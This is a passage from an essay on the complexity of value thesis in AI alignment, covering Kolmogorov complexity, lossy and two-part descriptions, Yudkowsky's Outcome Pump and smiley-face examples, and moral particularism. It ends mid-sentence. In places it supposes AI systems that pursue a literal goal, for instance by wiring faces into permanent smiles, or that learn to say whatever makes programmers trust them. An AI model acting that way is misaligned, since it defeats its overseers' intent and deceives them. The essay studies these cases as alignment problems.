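# The complexity of human values and what short goal statements lose

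## Goals, trained policies and description length

The complexity of value thesis holds that human values have no short description. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and it concerns how much information human values contain and how much of that information a written goal can carry. Judging the thesis requires a clear notion of a goal and a way to measure the length of a description. The mathematics for measuring description length has existed since the 1960s.

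Suppose an AI assistant has learned its conduct from many thousands of rated conversations. It is blunt when correcting a colleague's proof but gentle when correcting a bereaved person's arithmetic. It keeps confidences unless somebody is in danger, and how serious the danger must be depends on who confided in it and what they said. Nobody wrote these tendencies down. The assistant must now state in one paragraph what it cares about, and engineers will build a second system to pursue whatever it writes. How much of what the assistant learned would be missing from the second system?

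A 150-word paragraph has about 900 characters, or 7,200 bits at eight bits a character, so there are at most $2^{7200}$ such paragraphs. There are $2^{10000}$ ways to answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions, so nearly all of them have no paragraph of their own. The assistant's answers are not a random pick from among these, though, and may contain a good deal of pattern that makes a shorter description possible. Whether a paragraph is enough depends on how much pattern there is and how much its reader already knows.

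### What can count as a goal

A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds the results, and takes the action with the highest total. A *reward* is a number that a training process gives a learner after it acts. The training algorithm uses this number to make the computations behind well-rewarded actions more likely to run again. An *explicit goal* is an objective that an agent is meant to pursue, written as a sentence, a list of principles or a formula. A *policy* is the full mapping from situations to actions that a trained agent carries out, and a *disposition* is one tendency within that policy, such as the assistant's gentleness with the bereaved.

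People confuse the reward used in training with the goal of the trained system. This does little harm with a chess program, but in the assistant the two differ. Reward shaped the assistant's behaviour during training, but the assistant need not want reward, or have any concept of it, afterwards. Saying that the assistant has a utility function explains little, because one can be written for any policy. It assigns 1 to every history in which the agent acts as the policy dictates and 0 to every other, so the agent maximises utility just by following the policy. But that utility function is about as long as the policy, so its existence is no evidence that the policy follows from a short goal.

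Shard theory, a proposal from alignment researchers, holds that human values may consist of "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. In its main example, a baby sips apple juice, an inborn circuit responds to the sugar with reward, and the reward strengthens whatever led to the sip. The baby develops habits and then plans for getting juice, which are strongest in situations like those in which they formed. The baby ends up wanting juice rather than reward. On this account, an adult has a great many shards, and only some are active when that person writes a moral theory. "Maximise joy" sounds right until the person thinks of a case in which it plainly gives the wrong answer. Critics reply that little of this is new, and that twin studies find about half of the variation in personality traits to be heritable, which fits badly with values learned from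 scratch. Neither objection does much to weaken the claim that values are many context-triggered influences, and the question of description length depends only on that claim.

### The shortest program

The usual measure of the information in a single object is its Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin introduced independently in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define it as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and then halts:

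$$K(x) = \min\{\,\text{length}(p) : p \text{ prints } x \text{ and halts}\,\}$$

The definition extends from strings to functions, for which the program must return the right value for every input. A policy is a function from situations to actions, so it also has a Kolmogorov complexity.

A row of ten thousand 1s is simple in this sense. A fixed loop prints it, and the number 10,000 takes about 13 bits to write. The digits of π look random but are simple for the same reason. Most strings, however, have no such shortcut, and the proof is again a count: there are fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, so fewer than one string in $2^k$ can lose more than $k$ bits. Fewer than one in a thousand can lose more than ten. Partial regularity earns a partial saving. For $n$ independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the complexity is close to $n \cdot H(p)$, where

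$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the binary entropy. At nine heads in ten this comes to 0.47 bits a toss, a saving of about half.

The definition doesn't specify a programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi address this with a compiler argument. Adding a Java compiler written in Lisp to the shortest Java program for $x$ gives a Lisp program for $x$ that is longer by the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction, so the complexities of $x$ in the two languages differ by at most a constant $C$, which depends on the languages but not on $x$.

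The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it may matter a great deal for one particular object. Grünwald and Vitányi concede that a bare statement of the form "$K(a) = b$" is not very meaningful. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, criticises experimenters who estimated complexities of under 20 bits with a theorem whose hidden constant he puts at far more than 100. He also describes a machine that accepts a program only if it is written out twice. The machine can compute anything, but it doubles every complexity, so the constant bound holds only for machines without such waste. Human values are one particular object, so a figure in bits for them means something if it comes with a stated language and is large compared with the constant for switching to another language.

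### What the reader already knows

The conditional form, $K(x|y)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as an extra input, where the length of $y$ isn't counted. A string that repeats 01 half a million times has a short program whatever $y$ is, because one line of code prints it. Without extra input, a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. But if the reader already has that record on disk, the program only has to print the file, so it can be as short as the one for the repeating string. If the disk holds 1,024 such records, ten more bits are enough to specify which one.

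The tosses are still as complex as before. Their information is in $y$, the disk that somebody had to supply, and $K(x)$ can exceed $K(x|y) + K(y)$ by at most a small constant. The reader's copy must also be accurate. If one bit in a hundred is wrong, at places that the reader cannot guess, the corrections alone take about 81,000 bits, which is far less than a million but far more than "print the file" takes.

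The same is true of the assistant's paragraph. "Keep confidences unless somebody is in danger" is 45 characters long, but it is only informative to a reader who already knows what a confidence is and what people regard as danger. We therefore can't say how long a description of human values must be without specifying who will read it.

### Why every measured length is an upper bound

No program computes $K$ for every string. Suppose one did, and that it and a small search loop were together 1,000 bits long. The loop could go through all strings in order, find the first whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits, and print it. Writing the number 10,000 into the program adds fewer than 30 bits. So a program of about 1,030 bits would print a string that no program under 10,000 bits can print, which is a contradiction.

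Brute force fails for a related reason. If we run every program shorter than $x$ to find the shortest one that prints it, some never halt, and no general test identifies them. We can instead run the programs side by side for longer and longer, lowering the estimate of $K(x)$ each time a shorter program finishes with $x$ as its output. The estimate eventually reaches $K(x)$, but Vitányi proves that no procedure can determine when it has. He also proves that, for any fixed running time and any margin, the estimate is still too high by at least that margin for infinitely many strings. Conditional complexity has the same problem, since $K(x)$ is $K(x|y)$ with an empty $y$. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes the practical result, which is that exhibiting a program establishes an upper bound, but there is no general way to certify that the program is the shortest.

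This makes the debate about human values asymmetric. Someone who thinks they are simple could in principle win by producing the short description and checking it against cases. Someone who thinks they are complex is asserting a lower bound on description length, and such bounds mostly cannot be proved. Grünwald and Vitányi show that any sound formal system can prove only finitely many strings to be random. A long document of principles is proof only that its content takes at most that many bits. The failure of many clever people to find a shorter one is evidence, perhaps good evidence, that none exists, but not proof.

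In practice, researchers use a good compressor in place of the ideal one and hope that the difference is small. Vitányi defends this for natural data by assuming they contain no hidden mathematical construction, like the one behind the digits of π, that an ordinary compressor would miss. It is debatable whether a record of human judgements satisfies this assumption.

### Right in most cases

A one-paragraph description may be useful without being right in every case. A *lossy description* reproduces its object within a permitted error. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon began, is the study of how many bits a given tolerance for error saves.

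Reproducing 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts with no pattern in them takes 1,000 bits. If only 900 need to be correct, a single stored list can stand in for every list that differs from it in at most 100 places. There are roughly $2^{469}$ of those, where the exponent is $1000 \cdot H(0.1)$ and $H$ is the binary entropy function. Covering all $2^{1000}$ possible lists therefore takes about $2^{531}$ stored lists, and specifying one of them takes 531 bits, so tolerating 100 errors shortens the description by nearly half. In general, the description needs $1 - H(d)$ bits per verdict, where $d$ is the tolerated share of errors. This falls to 0.19 bits at one error in four and to zero at one in two, since guessing does as well.

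That curve is an average over patternless lists. Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2010), in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that the curves for individual objects take many shapes, many of them far from Shannon's. A handful of principles might settle nineteen in twenty everyday cases and leave a remainder that takes a very long description, or the length required might rise steadily from the start. The general theory doesn't determine which of these holds for human values.

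A policy also has to deal with an unlimited supply of situations, where a list of verdicts is finite. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, adapt the measure accordingly. Their *task complexity* is the length of the shortest program whose average score on a task $T$ reaches a chosen level $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min\{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\,\}$$

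The conditional form, $C(T_\delta|\theta)$, lets the program use the weights $\theta$ of a pretrained model, which is a language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet trained on how to behave. The weights don't count toward the program's length. Both $C(T_\delta)$ and $C(T_\delta|\theta)$ rise or stay level as $\delta$ rises. Neither is computable, so the lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured for mathematics, translation and instruction following are upper bounds. The score is an average over a distribution of cases chosen by the experimenter, so a program can reach 99 per cent and still be wrong in every rare case.

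### A rule and its exceptions

A description can state a rule and then list the cases in which the rule fails. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the shortest such *two-part code* for $x$, consisting of a model and whatever the model leaves unexplained, is as long as the shortest description of any kind, $K(x)$, up to a constant. In their example, a table of astronomical observations, the law of gravity is the model and the measurement errors are what it leaves unexplained.

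Suppose the assistant has given 1,000 verdicts about confidences, and the 45-character sentence above gets 950 of them right. The sentence takes 360 bits. Identifying the fifty exceptions separately takes 500 bits, but encoding them as a set takes under 300. The rule and the encoded set together take about 650 bits, compared with 1,000 for a bare list of verdicts. Adding a thirty-character clause takes another 240 bits, so it would have to remove about 45 of the fifty exceptions to shorten the description. With 100,000 verdicts and 5,000 exceptions, the same clause shortens the description once it removes about sixty. The more cases a description has to cover, the longer its best rule can usefully be, provided that the exceptions have some pattern a clause can capture.

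An explicit goal keeps the first part of such a code, the rule, and omits the second, the exceptions. Engineers who build a new system from the assistant's paragraph therefore lose the exceptions unless the system already knows enough to fill them in. Grünwald and Vitányi call the second part accidental information, a term that fits an astronomer's measurement errors. Some of the assistant's exceptions will also be accidental, such as those that come from a tired rater's mistakes. Others will be the cases its users most want to keep, and counting bits does not distinguish between the two kinds.

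## The claim that human values have no short description

If the complexity of value thesis is right, no sentence, however clever, could replace the assistant's paragraph and eliminate the exceptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, developed the thesis in a series of essays from 2007 onwards. Its fullest statement is *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment to which he was a main contributor.

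### What the thesis asserts

The entry argues that an AI would need a large amount of data in its preferences to do the right thing without looking at humans again. Such an AI gets no further advice and asks no questions, so its preferences must contain everything it needs to choose well by the time its builders finish. The entry summarizes the thesis as "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences."

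A "meta" solution is a goal that specifies how the AI should find out what is good. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that notices ambiguities in what people have taught it and asks about them, and one that models what people mean and acts on it. The thesis allows a short goal of this kind and rules out only short *object-level* preferences, such as "maximise happiness" with a fixed rule for recognising happiness.

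According to Arbital, the thesis is true if no workable and morally acceptable method of building AI offers a reliably knowable way to write an AI's object-level preferences briefly and still have the AI achieve enough of the possible value, on a reasonable definition of value. "Enough" might mean 90 per cent, or even 20, so the thesis is about approximate descriptions, with the error measured by the value lost. Because the method must be reliably knowable, a short goal that happened to work would not refute the thesis if nobody could tell it apart from the ones that fail.

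The condition about acceptable methods excludes a case Arbital imagines, in which a machine with only 100 states re-runs whole evolutionary histories, creates and discards a hundred billion intelligent species, and picks out one that resembles humanity. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so this machine would make human values simple by that measure. Even a serial number for one species in a hundred billion is only 37 bits long. Li and Vitányi treat strings that compress only with a lot of effort as a separate case, and values might be like that. Arbital sets the machine aside because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and destroy minds that matter morally. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* therefore claims more than the thesis needs when it attributes high Kolmogorov complexity to human values, and the extra claim might be false.

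People often confuse the complexity of value thesis with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an AI of any level of ability could have almost any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. If that is true, AI systems don't become good merely by becoming intelligent. But goodness might still be easy to program if a goal that captured human values were hardly longer than "make diamonds", because a careful engineer could simply write it in. The complexity of value thesis is the further claim that no goal that short captures human values.

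One reader commenting on the Arbital entry questions whether the degree of complexity matters, because hardly anyone would irrevocably commit the future to a specification written in the next few years, even if every human were certain of wanting only diamonds. The reply was that it matters for modest tasks. If simple tests could separate good outcomes from catastrophic ones in everyday tasks, engineers could build a limited AI safely and leave the long-term questions open. But if even "paint all the cars pink" needs a long list of unstated conditions to stop the AI from filling galaxies with pink cars, complexity is a problem even for people with modest ambitions.

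### Evolution, wishes and smiles

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) argues that human desires came from a single goal that "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". That goal is inclusive genetic fitness, the one criterion by which natural selection favours genes. It is roughly the number of copies a gene leaves, counting those in relatives. An animal that pursued fitness directly would have to know that eating fat in autumn helps it survive the winter and breed in spring, which no early brain could work out. Selection instead produced brains that found fat, sugar, sex and allies rewarding, because these had gone together with reproduction in the past. When brains later became able to plan, they planned how to get these same rewards, which was a far smaller change than rebuilding motivation around fitness. As a result, people enjoy sex with contraception, and music that does nothing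 for their genes.

Later the same month, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) described an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also make some outcomes more likely than others by setting a probability of reset for each. If heads causes a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, a fair coin ends up tails 99 times in a hundred. The pump does not understand English or have wishes of its own.

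The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user is in a wheelchair and can't reach her. The user holds up a photograph so that the pump's scanners can identify her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has a button for registering regret, but it steers away from futures in which anyone presses it, so a burning beam crushes the user before they can. Forbidding futures in which the building is blown apart doesn't help much, because the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

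Each patch forbids one event, but the user objects to these events because of what they lead to. The user wants the mother alive, unburned and not terrified. To save her, the user would accept the death of the family dog, with regret, but might hesitate if it meant the death of a convicted murderer or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. A wish that anticipated every way events could go would have to list all the user's judgements. Yudkowsky grants that these judgements have a finite description, since a brain is finite, but a finite description can still be very long. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

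The example doesn't quite support such a general conclusion. The pump multiplies each future's ordinary probability by its chance of escaping a reset. If rescues are ten thousand times as common as explosions that throw people clear, the explosion becomes the more likely result only when its chance of escaping a reset is more than ten thousand times that of a rescue. At a weaker setting, a fire crew would usually carry out the rescue. The short wish is dangerous because the pump optimises for it so strongly. Under weaker optimisation, the ordinary course of events would supply much of what the wish leaves out. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 to say that he had not predicted AI systems would be unable to understand human values. He writes that his subject was the complexity of what an AI has to be made to want.

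Instead of writing the wish down, one could teach it by example. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human, and that the smiley faces would certainly not fool it.

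Yudkowsky replies in *Magical Categories* (2008) that good vision wouldn't prevent the mistake. His toy training set has three smiles with positive labels and eight pictures of frowns, cats and vehicles with negative ones. The machine must then classify a new smile and two molecular smiley faces. A category that includes only the new smile fits all eleven labels, but so does one that includes all three, so the labels don't favour the category Hibbard wanted. Many other categories would fit too. There are $2^{65536}$ black-and-white images 256 pixels square, and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to sort them into smiles and the rest. A person rejects the molecular faces because of what they want a smile to stand for, which played no part in telling smiles from the other training pictures.

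Hibbard's reply is still partly right. The choice between the categories depends on how the machine generalises, and a machine that already had human-like concepts might well choose as he hoped. Conditional description length measures this same dependence on the reader. But Yudkowsky's further reply applies even to such a machine. It could have a perfect concept of a human smile and wire people's faces into permanent smiles, because the category it had learned correctly would still be the wrong goal.

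His conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), is more hopeful than the essays may sound. He argues that a beneficial superintelligence can be built, though not with a simple design, and recommends detailed learning from human values as the basis for further reflection.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a powerful, literal-minded genie that enforces one moral theory throughout the universe, and they expect bad results from every theory they try. They also describe an experiment in which men pointed to the more attractive of two faces in photographs, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and those who didn't readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite brain research in which habit and deliberate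 planning involve different valuation processes, and the value of a thing depends on a changing point of reference.

The photograph experiment is evidence that people describe their values badly, but values that are hard to describe can still have a short description. English speakers, for example, pronounce the plural *-s* in three ways, following a short rule that few of them could state. The brain research bears more directly on length, but it concerns the values people have now. Muehlhauser and Helm allow that the values people would hold after reflection, with more knowledge and fewer contradictions, might be simpler and easier to specify. In that case, the values most worth giving to a machine could have a short description even if present values do not.

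### Independent facts

Arbital lists three claims that together would imply the thesis. *Intrinsic complexity* is the claim that what we want from an AI consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. *Incompressibility* is the claim that attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction will happen to produce highly valuable outcomes. *Fragility*, which concerns optimisation more than description length, is the claim that leaving a small part out of a specification can lose nearly all of the value.

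The usual illustration of intrinsic complexity is the philosopher William Frankena's 1973 list of things people value for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* ranks it among the most comprehensive of its kind. It includes life and health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love and friendship, fairness, achievement, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these seem to be means to others. For instance, perhaps we want freedom because it tends to make people happier. Arbital's test is to look for something that would produce more happiness than freedom does, such as brains fixed permanently at maximum happiness. Anyone who objects to that outcome values freedom, or something else the outcome lacks, for its own sake.

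The list is only about 600 characters long, or some 4,900 bits, so the length of a description of human values must come from defining the terms rather than from the number of goods. According to Arbital, many of the terms probably have no simple definition that separates the valuable form of a thing from the worthless one. Frankena left some of them open, writing of pleasures "of all or certain kinds".

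Arbital uses an imaginary conversation between a programmer and an AI to show what defining "worthwhile happiness" might involve, though it introduces the conversation as a very bad example. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation it suggests a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and after more, a human living in a perfect simulation. The programmer says that beliefs should be true and relationships real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. It has to keep asking because it can't derive the next answer from the earlier ones. Arbital compares the task to writing by hand a rule that recognises pictures of cats, which it considers impossible. But programs learn to recognise cats from examples, so the comparison also suggests that they might learn values that way. A handful of corrections is also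 too few to show whether later ones would begin to follow from earlier ones, in which case the facts would not be independent.

Intrinsic complexity and the first half of incompressibility are nearly the same claim, because facts that no simple rule generates have no short description. The second half, about instructions that happen to produce good outcomes, is a separate claim. Something simple may best satisfy complex preferences, as when a diner with elaborate tastes likes plain rice best. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that human values are complex but argues that they could still lead to a simple future. If the best future were simple, a short goal could describe it, although we would need our full values to recognise it as the best. The thesis would then hold only because it includes the words "reliably knowable".

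### Counting the short descriptions

Arbital's main reason for expecting every short formula to fail is a counting argument. The entry states that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, but that figure is for a saving of ten bits, not ten bytes. Ten bytes are 80 bits, and there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in $2^{80}$, or about one in $10^{24}$, can be shortened by more than that.

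The correction strengthens the argument when applied to a string drawn at random, but human values, like the digits of π, were not drawn at random. Mayr (2025), in *Information and Descriptive Complexity*, points out that the images, videos and documents people use every day are extremely compressible, because people have no interest in random noise. Values came from evolution, upbringing and culture, so they very probably contain a lot of pattern too.

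A companion page, Arbital's *Most complex things are not very compressible*, argues that complex things usually can't be compressed very far unless a simple algorithm generated them. *Romeo and Juliet*, for example, compresses well compared with random text, but it would be astonishing if a 100-state Turing machine printed it word for word. Similarly, a 10-kilobyte file that shrinks to 2 kilobytes will almost certainly never shrink to one byte, since any given compressor can reduce at most 256 files to that size.

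The counting argument establishes only a burden of proof. Fewer than $2^{81}$ objects have descriptions of 80 bits or less, so anyone who thinks human values are among them needs a reason, like the one we have for π, where we know the short program. The origin of values doesn't supply one, even though natural selection has a simple criterion and the laws of physics may be simple too, because selection worked through one particular sequence of climates, predators, mutations and accidents. A description has to include every accident that affected what people want, unless it recreates the whole history, which is the computation Arbital rules out. The history in *Thou Art Godshatter* therefore supports the thesis better than the count does. It doesn't yield a number of bits, and values could still compress a great deal, perhaps from a library to a book, but it makes compression to a sentence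 unlikely, at least for a reader that knows nothing about people.

### No simple core

Factual reasoning also covers an enormous variety of cases, but according to Arbital it has a simple core. In its ideal form, it consists of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit trees, recognise poisonous snakes and work out who was plotting against them. The same brains later worked out general relativity, because the earlier problems had already required enough of the general method. An AI that learns to answer many kinds of factual question should learn the method in the same way and then be able to answer questions unlike any in its training.

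If the thesis is right, values have many independent parts and no such method at the centre. An AI that has learned to act well on moral problems A, B and C may fail on D, because D may depend on a part that the others did not involve. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long public dispute. No collection of labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would settle whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition, so the considerations her case raises did not affect the labels. Arbital concludes that we should be suspicious of an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere, since it is more likely to have learned to say what makes its programmers trust it than to have discovered the core of morality.

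The lack of a core alone doesn't justify that suspicion. People teach one another "don't deceive" quickly and easily, and a post by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, attributes this to the complex response already hidden in the learner's brain. The post warns against expecting methods that work on humans to work on AI. But the same explanation implies that an AI with much of the same background could extend a moral lesson to new cases, with no simple core and no deceit.

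The core of factual reasoning is also less compact in practice than in theory. Weighting every hypothesis by its shortest description requires Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, and working scientists rely on much accumulated technique. Still, errors about facts are easier to correct than errors about values, because observations expose them. An astronomer with a false belief about a planet's orbit will eventually fail to find the planet where they expect it. An AI with a mistaken value can predict everything correctly and still act badly, and only human judgements can correct that value. In a case as new as Schiavo's was, people may not have made those judgements yet.

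## Whether a single principle could capture values

Utilitarians think morality has a simple core. According to hedonistic utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham made famous in the eighteenth century, we should do whatever yields the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. The last ten words of that sentence are 60 characters long, or 480 bits. On this theory, friendship, knowledge, freedom and everything else on Frankena's list matter only because of the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent. If people would accept this theory after thinking it through, the complexity of value thesis is false.

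### Hedonism in one line

The many rules of everyday morality don't by themselves rule out a single underlying principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes *standards*, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from *guides*, which people follow when deciding what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains what counts as success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor. Utilitarians regard "keep your promises" as a guide. On this view, our many moral rules would resemble the digits of π, which a short program can generate, although deriving the rules would also require a great many facts about the world.

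A one-line principle such as "maximize pleasure" may be incomplete. It leaves open whether to maximize total or average pleasure, and whether two identical copies of a happy mind count once or twice. Each question with two answers adds one bit, so twenty of them would add only 20 bits, although a wrong answer to any one could lead to a very different future. The word "pleasure" is harder to specify. A definition would have to settle, for example, whether a program that stores its reward as a number in a register feels ten times as much pleasure when the number is ten times as large. Pointing to humans and animals doesn't settle this, because a universe arranged for maximum pleasure might contain neither. Utilitarians have no agreed formal test for finding pleasure in an arbitrary physical system, so nobody knows how long their theory would be if it were written for a reader without the concept.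 It would probably still be much shorter than a description of everything people care about.

Critics usually object that hedonism gives the wrong answer in cases such as that of the brains fixed permanently at maximum happiness. Peter Singer and other utilitarians reply that our intuitions about such cases are poor evidence, because they come from natural selection and upbringing, neither of which had much to do with finding out what is good. People also explain choices they never made, as the experiment with the swapped photographs showed, so a fluent explanation of why the happy brains are missing something is weak evidence that they are.

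The same argument applies to pleasure. Selection also gave us our enjoyment of sugar and sex, and presumably our conviction that enjoyment is good. A hedonist who dismisses the intuition that truth matters because evolution produced it therefore needs a reason to keep the intuition that pleasure matters. Hedonists often say that we don't need an intuition, since anyone in severe pain knows directly that it is bad. That may be true, but the one-line theory also requires that nothing except pleasure and pain is good or bad in itself, and people can't learn that from being in pain.

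### Simple on reflection

The computer engineer Wei Dai has made a more cautious case for simplicity, without claiming that hedonism is true. He suggests that our actual values may be those we would hold in *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person has adjusted their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together. Much of what looks like value now might turn out to be mere behaviour, which we would drop after enough thought.

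He uses boredom as an example. He gets bored, but sees no clear reason to turn boredom into a preference about the future. When he asks himself why he dislikes the idea of people happily repeating one experience forever, he finds an aversion to things that look too easy. He suspects this aversion comes from wanting to seem like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he doesn't want to base his values on that. He thinks we have to construct preferences out of our intuitions, so we need a reason to include each proposed value, not just the lack of a reason to discard it.

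One critic replied that a brain holds a lot of data, and that expecting it all to amount to a simple summary is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that at least some of this complexity is surely irrelevant, such as how easily some people become addicted to gambling, and that the critic needed a further argument to show that a substantial part of it matters. Another critic pointed out that some values tend to survive reflection because they influence it. For example, a parent considering whether to keep caring about their children in particular does so as someone who already cares about them. Dai accepted that people who start with different intuitions may end up with different values, so someone who begins with a strong conviction that morality must be simple could end up with simple values while someone else does not.

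This limits the thesis. *Thou Art Godshatter* uses evolutionary history to explain why human motivation is complicated, but showing that it would stay complicated after reflection takes a further argument. Still, Dai raises only the possibility of endorsing a simple utility function, and offers none that he expects to endorse. Arbital's version of the thesis requires a short goal that people could reliably know to be good, and a goal that we might accept after decades of reflection does not yet meet that condition. Dai preferred to work on the underlying philosophical questions before writing any values into an AI.

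### Duties, kindness and the torturer's brow

Opponents of the single principle disagree about what should replace it. In 1930, W. D. Ross proposed a short list of *prima facie* duties, including keeping promises, showing gratitude, being just and not causing harm. Each duty always counts in favour of an act, though another may outweigh it. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, describes someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and sees a car accident on the way. On Ross's view, they should break the promise to help the victim, but they owe the friend an apology because the promise still counts. A hedonist would also help, but would give the promise no weight beyond its effects on pleasure and pain.

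Ross's list of seven duties is hardly longer than the hedonist's one-line principle, but it doesn't include a formula for resolving conflicts between duties. A fixed ranking would take only 13 bits to specify, since seven duties can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but it would give absurd results. Helping an accident victim matters more than keeping a promise to meet for lunch, while keeping a promise to a dying parent matters more than doing a stranger a small favour. The weights depend on the case, and Ross left them to judgement. If a full statement of his theory would be very long, the length would have to come from specifying those weights.

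McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows. Such a person is "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way". Suppose a friend asks whether her novel is ready to send to publishers, and it isn't. If our rule is to spare people's feelings, we praise the book, and publishers reject it. So we amend the rule to telling the truth when the person can still use it. If she is dying and will never write another draft, the amended rule no longer requires the truth, and perhaps a kind person would talk about the chapters they enjoyed. But if she has always despised that sort of comfort, this would be unkind too. McDowell expects that every code, applied mechanically, will sometimes give a result that the person who wrote it thinks is wrong, even though they haven't changed their mind.

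He also appeals to hard cases. According to *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a lecture handout on the paper, his argument is that anyone who thinks we deduce moral verdicts from rules must think hard cases only seem hard, because a cleverer person could deduce the answer. A defender of rules can accept this without much difficulty, since the rules of chess fit on a page and grandmasters still find some positions very hard.

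McDowell's deeper argument comes from Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add two, writes the series correctly up to 1,000, and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, insisting that he is doing the same as before. Restating the rule may not help, because he can misunderstand the restatement too. The rest of us agree because the same continuation seems natural to us, and people who share a moral code depend on the same kind of agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reasoning seems to apply wherever people use concepts at all, so it shows nothing special about morality. It also shows nothing about length, since a program that adds two takes a few bytes even though the pupil can misread "add two". McDowell establishes that a code needs a suitable reader, which is also why conditional description length can be so much shorter than unconditional description length.

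Jonathan Dancy goes further than Ross. He is the best-known defender of *moral particularism*, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he bases it on *holism* about reasons, the claim that a feature which is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Wiping the sweat from a tired nurse's forehead is considerate, which is a reason to do it. Wiping a torturer's brow is also considerate, but Dancy thinks that in this case being considerate doesn't count in the act's favour at all. On a view like Ross's, it would count a little but be outweighed by other considerations.

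An opponent can write the exceptions into the principle: we should keep our promises unless the promised act is immoral, somebody forced the promise out of us, and so on. Dancy replies that this process has no obvious stopping point, and that the finished product would not be a reason. The absence of force doesn't count in favour of keeping a promise, but only allows the promise itself to count. That seems right about reasons, but it doesn't show that the list of conditions is long. If a corridor lamp has a switch at each end of the corridor, pushing one switch up turns the lamp on or off depending on the position of the other, yet one short rule covers every case. Dancy has called principles of this sort "cosmic accidents" if reasons are holistic, but the lamp's rule holds because of how the switches are wired. Holism makes values long to state only if there are very many conditions with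 little pattern among them, and a handful of examples can't establish that.

### What finite learners show

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from a similar reversal. We learn that an act broke a promise and judge it wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and we judge it right. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result, and we judge it wrong again. Each change is due to a fact we can describe without moral words.

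Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the facts that make acts wrong must form a pattern. People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples but apply it to acts unlike any they have met. The best explanation, they argue, is that wrong acts have something in common besides being wrong, and that learners pick it up.

Particularists can cite Wittgenstein's remarks on games. One game shares a feature with a second, which shares a different feature with a third, but no single feature is common to them all. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games still have in common that each has at least one feature from some set. As Tsu points out, this need not be as empty as it sounds, because a list of features can cover a game that somebody invents tomorrow, while a list of existing games can't.

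The particularists have two answers. Tsu borrows Jay Garfield's argument that people, with their limited minds, could learn such a pattern only if it were short and clear. Nobody has produced a convincing formula even for "game", so we have reason to doubt that there is one. If learners are supposed to pick up a pattern they can't state, Tsu asks how they do it. Dancy answers that experience teaches us what to look out for without giving us a rule. He compares moral knowledge to knowing the word "and", which a competent speaker understands in "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without any core meaning that covers all three.

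But whatever the speaker knows about "and" is in a finite head. Suppose that $L$ is a complete description of a newborn learner and $E$ a complete record of everything that later taught it. Running $L$ on $E$ reproduces the adult's dispositions $D$, so

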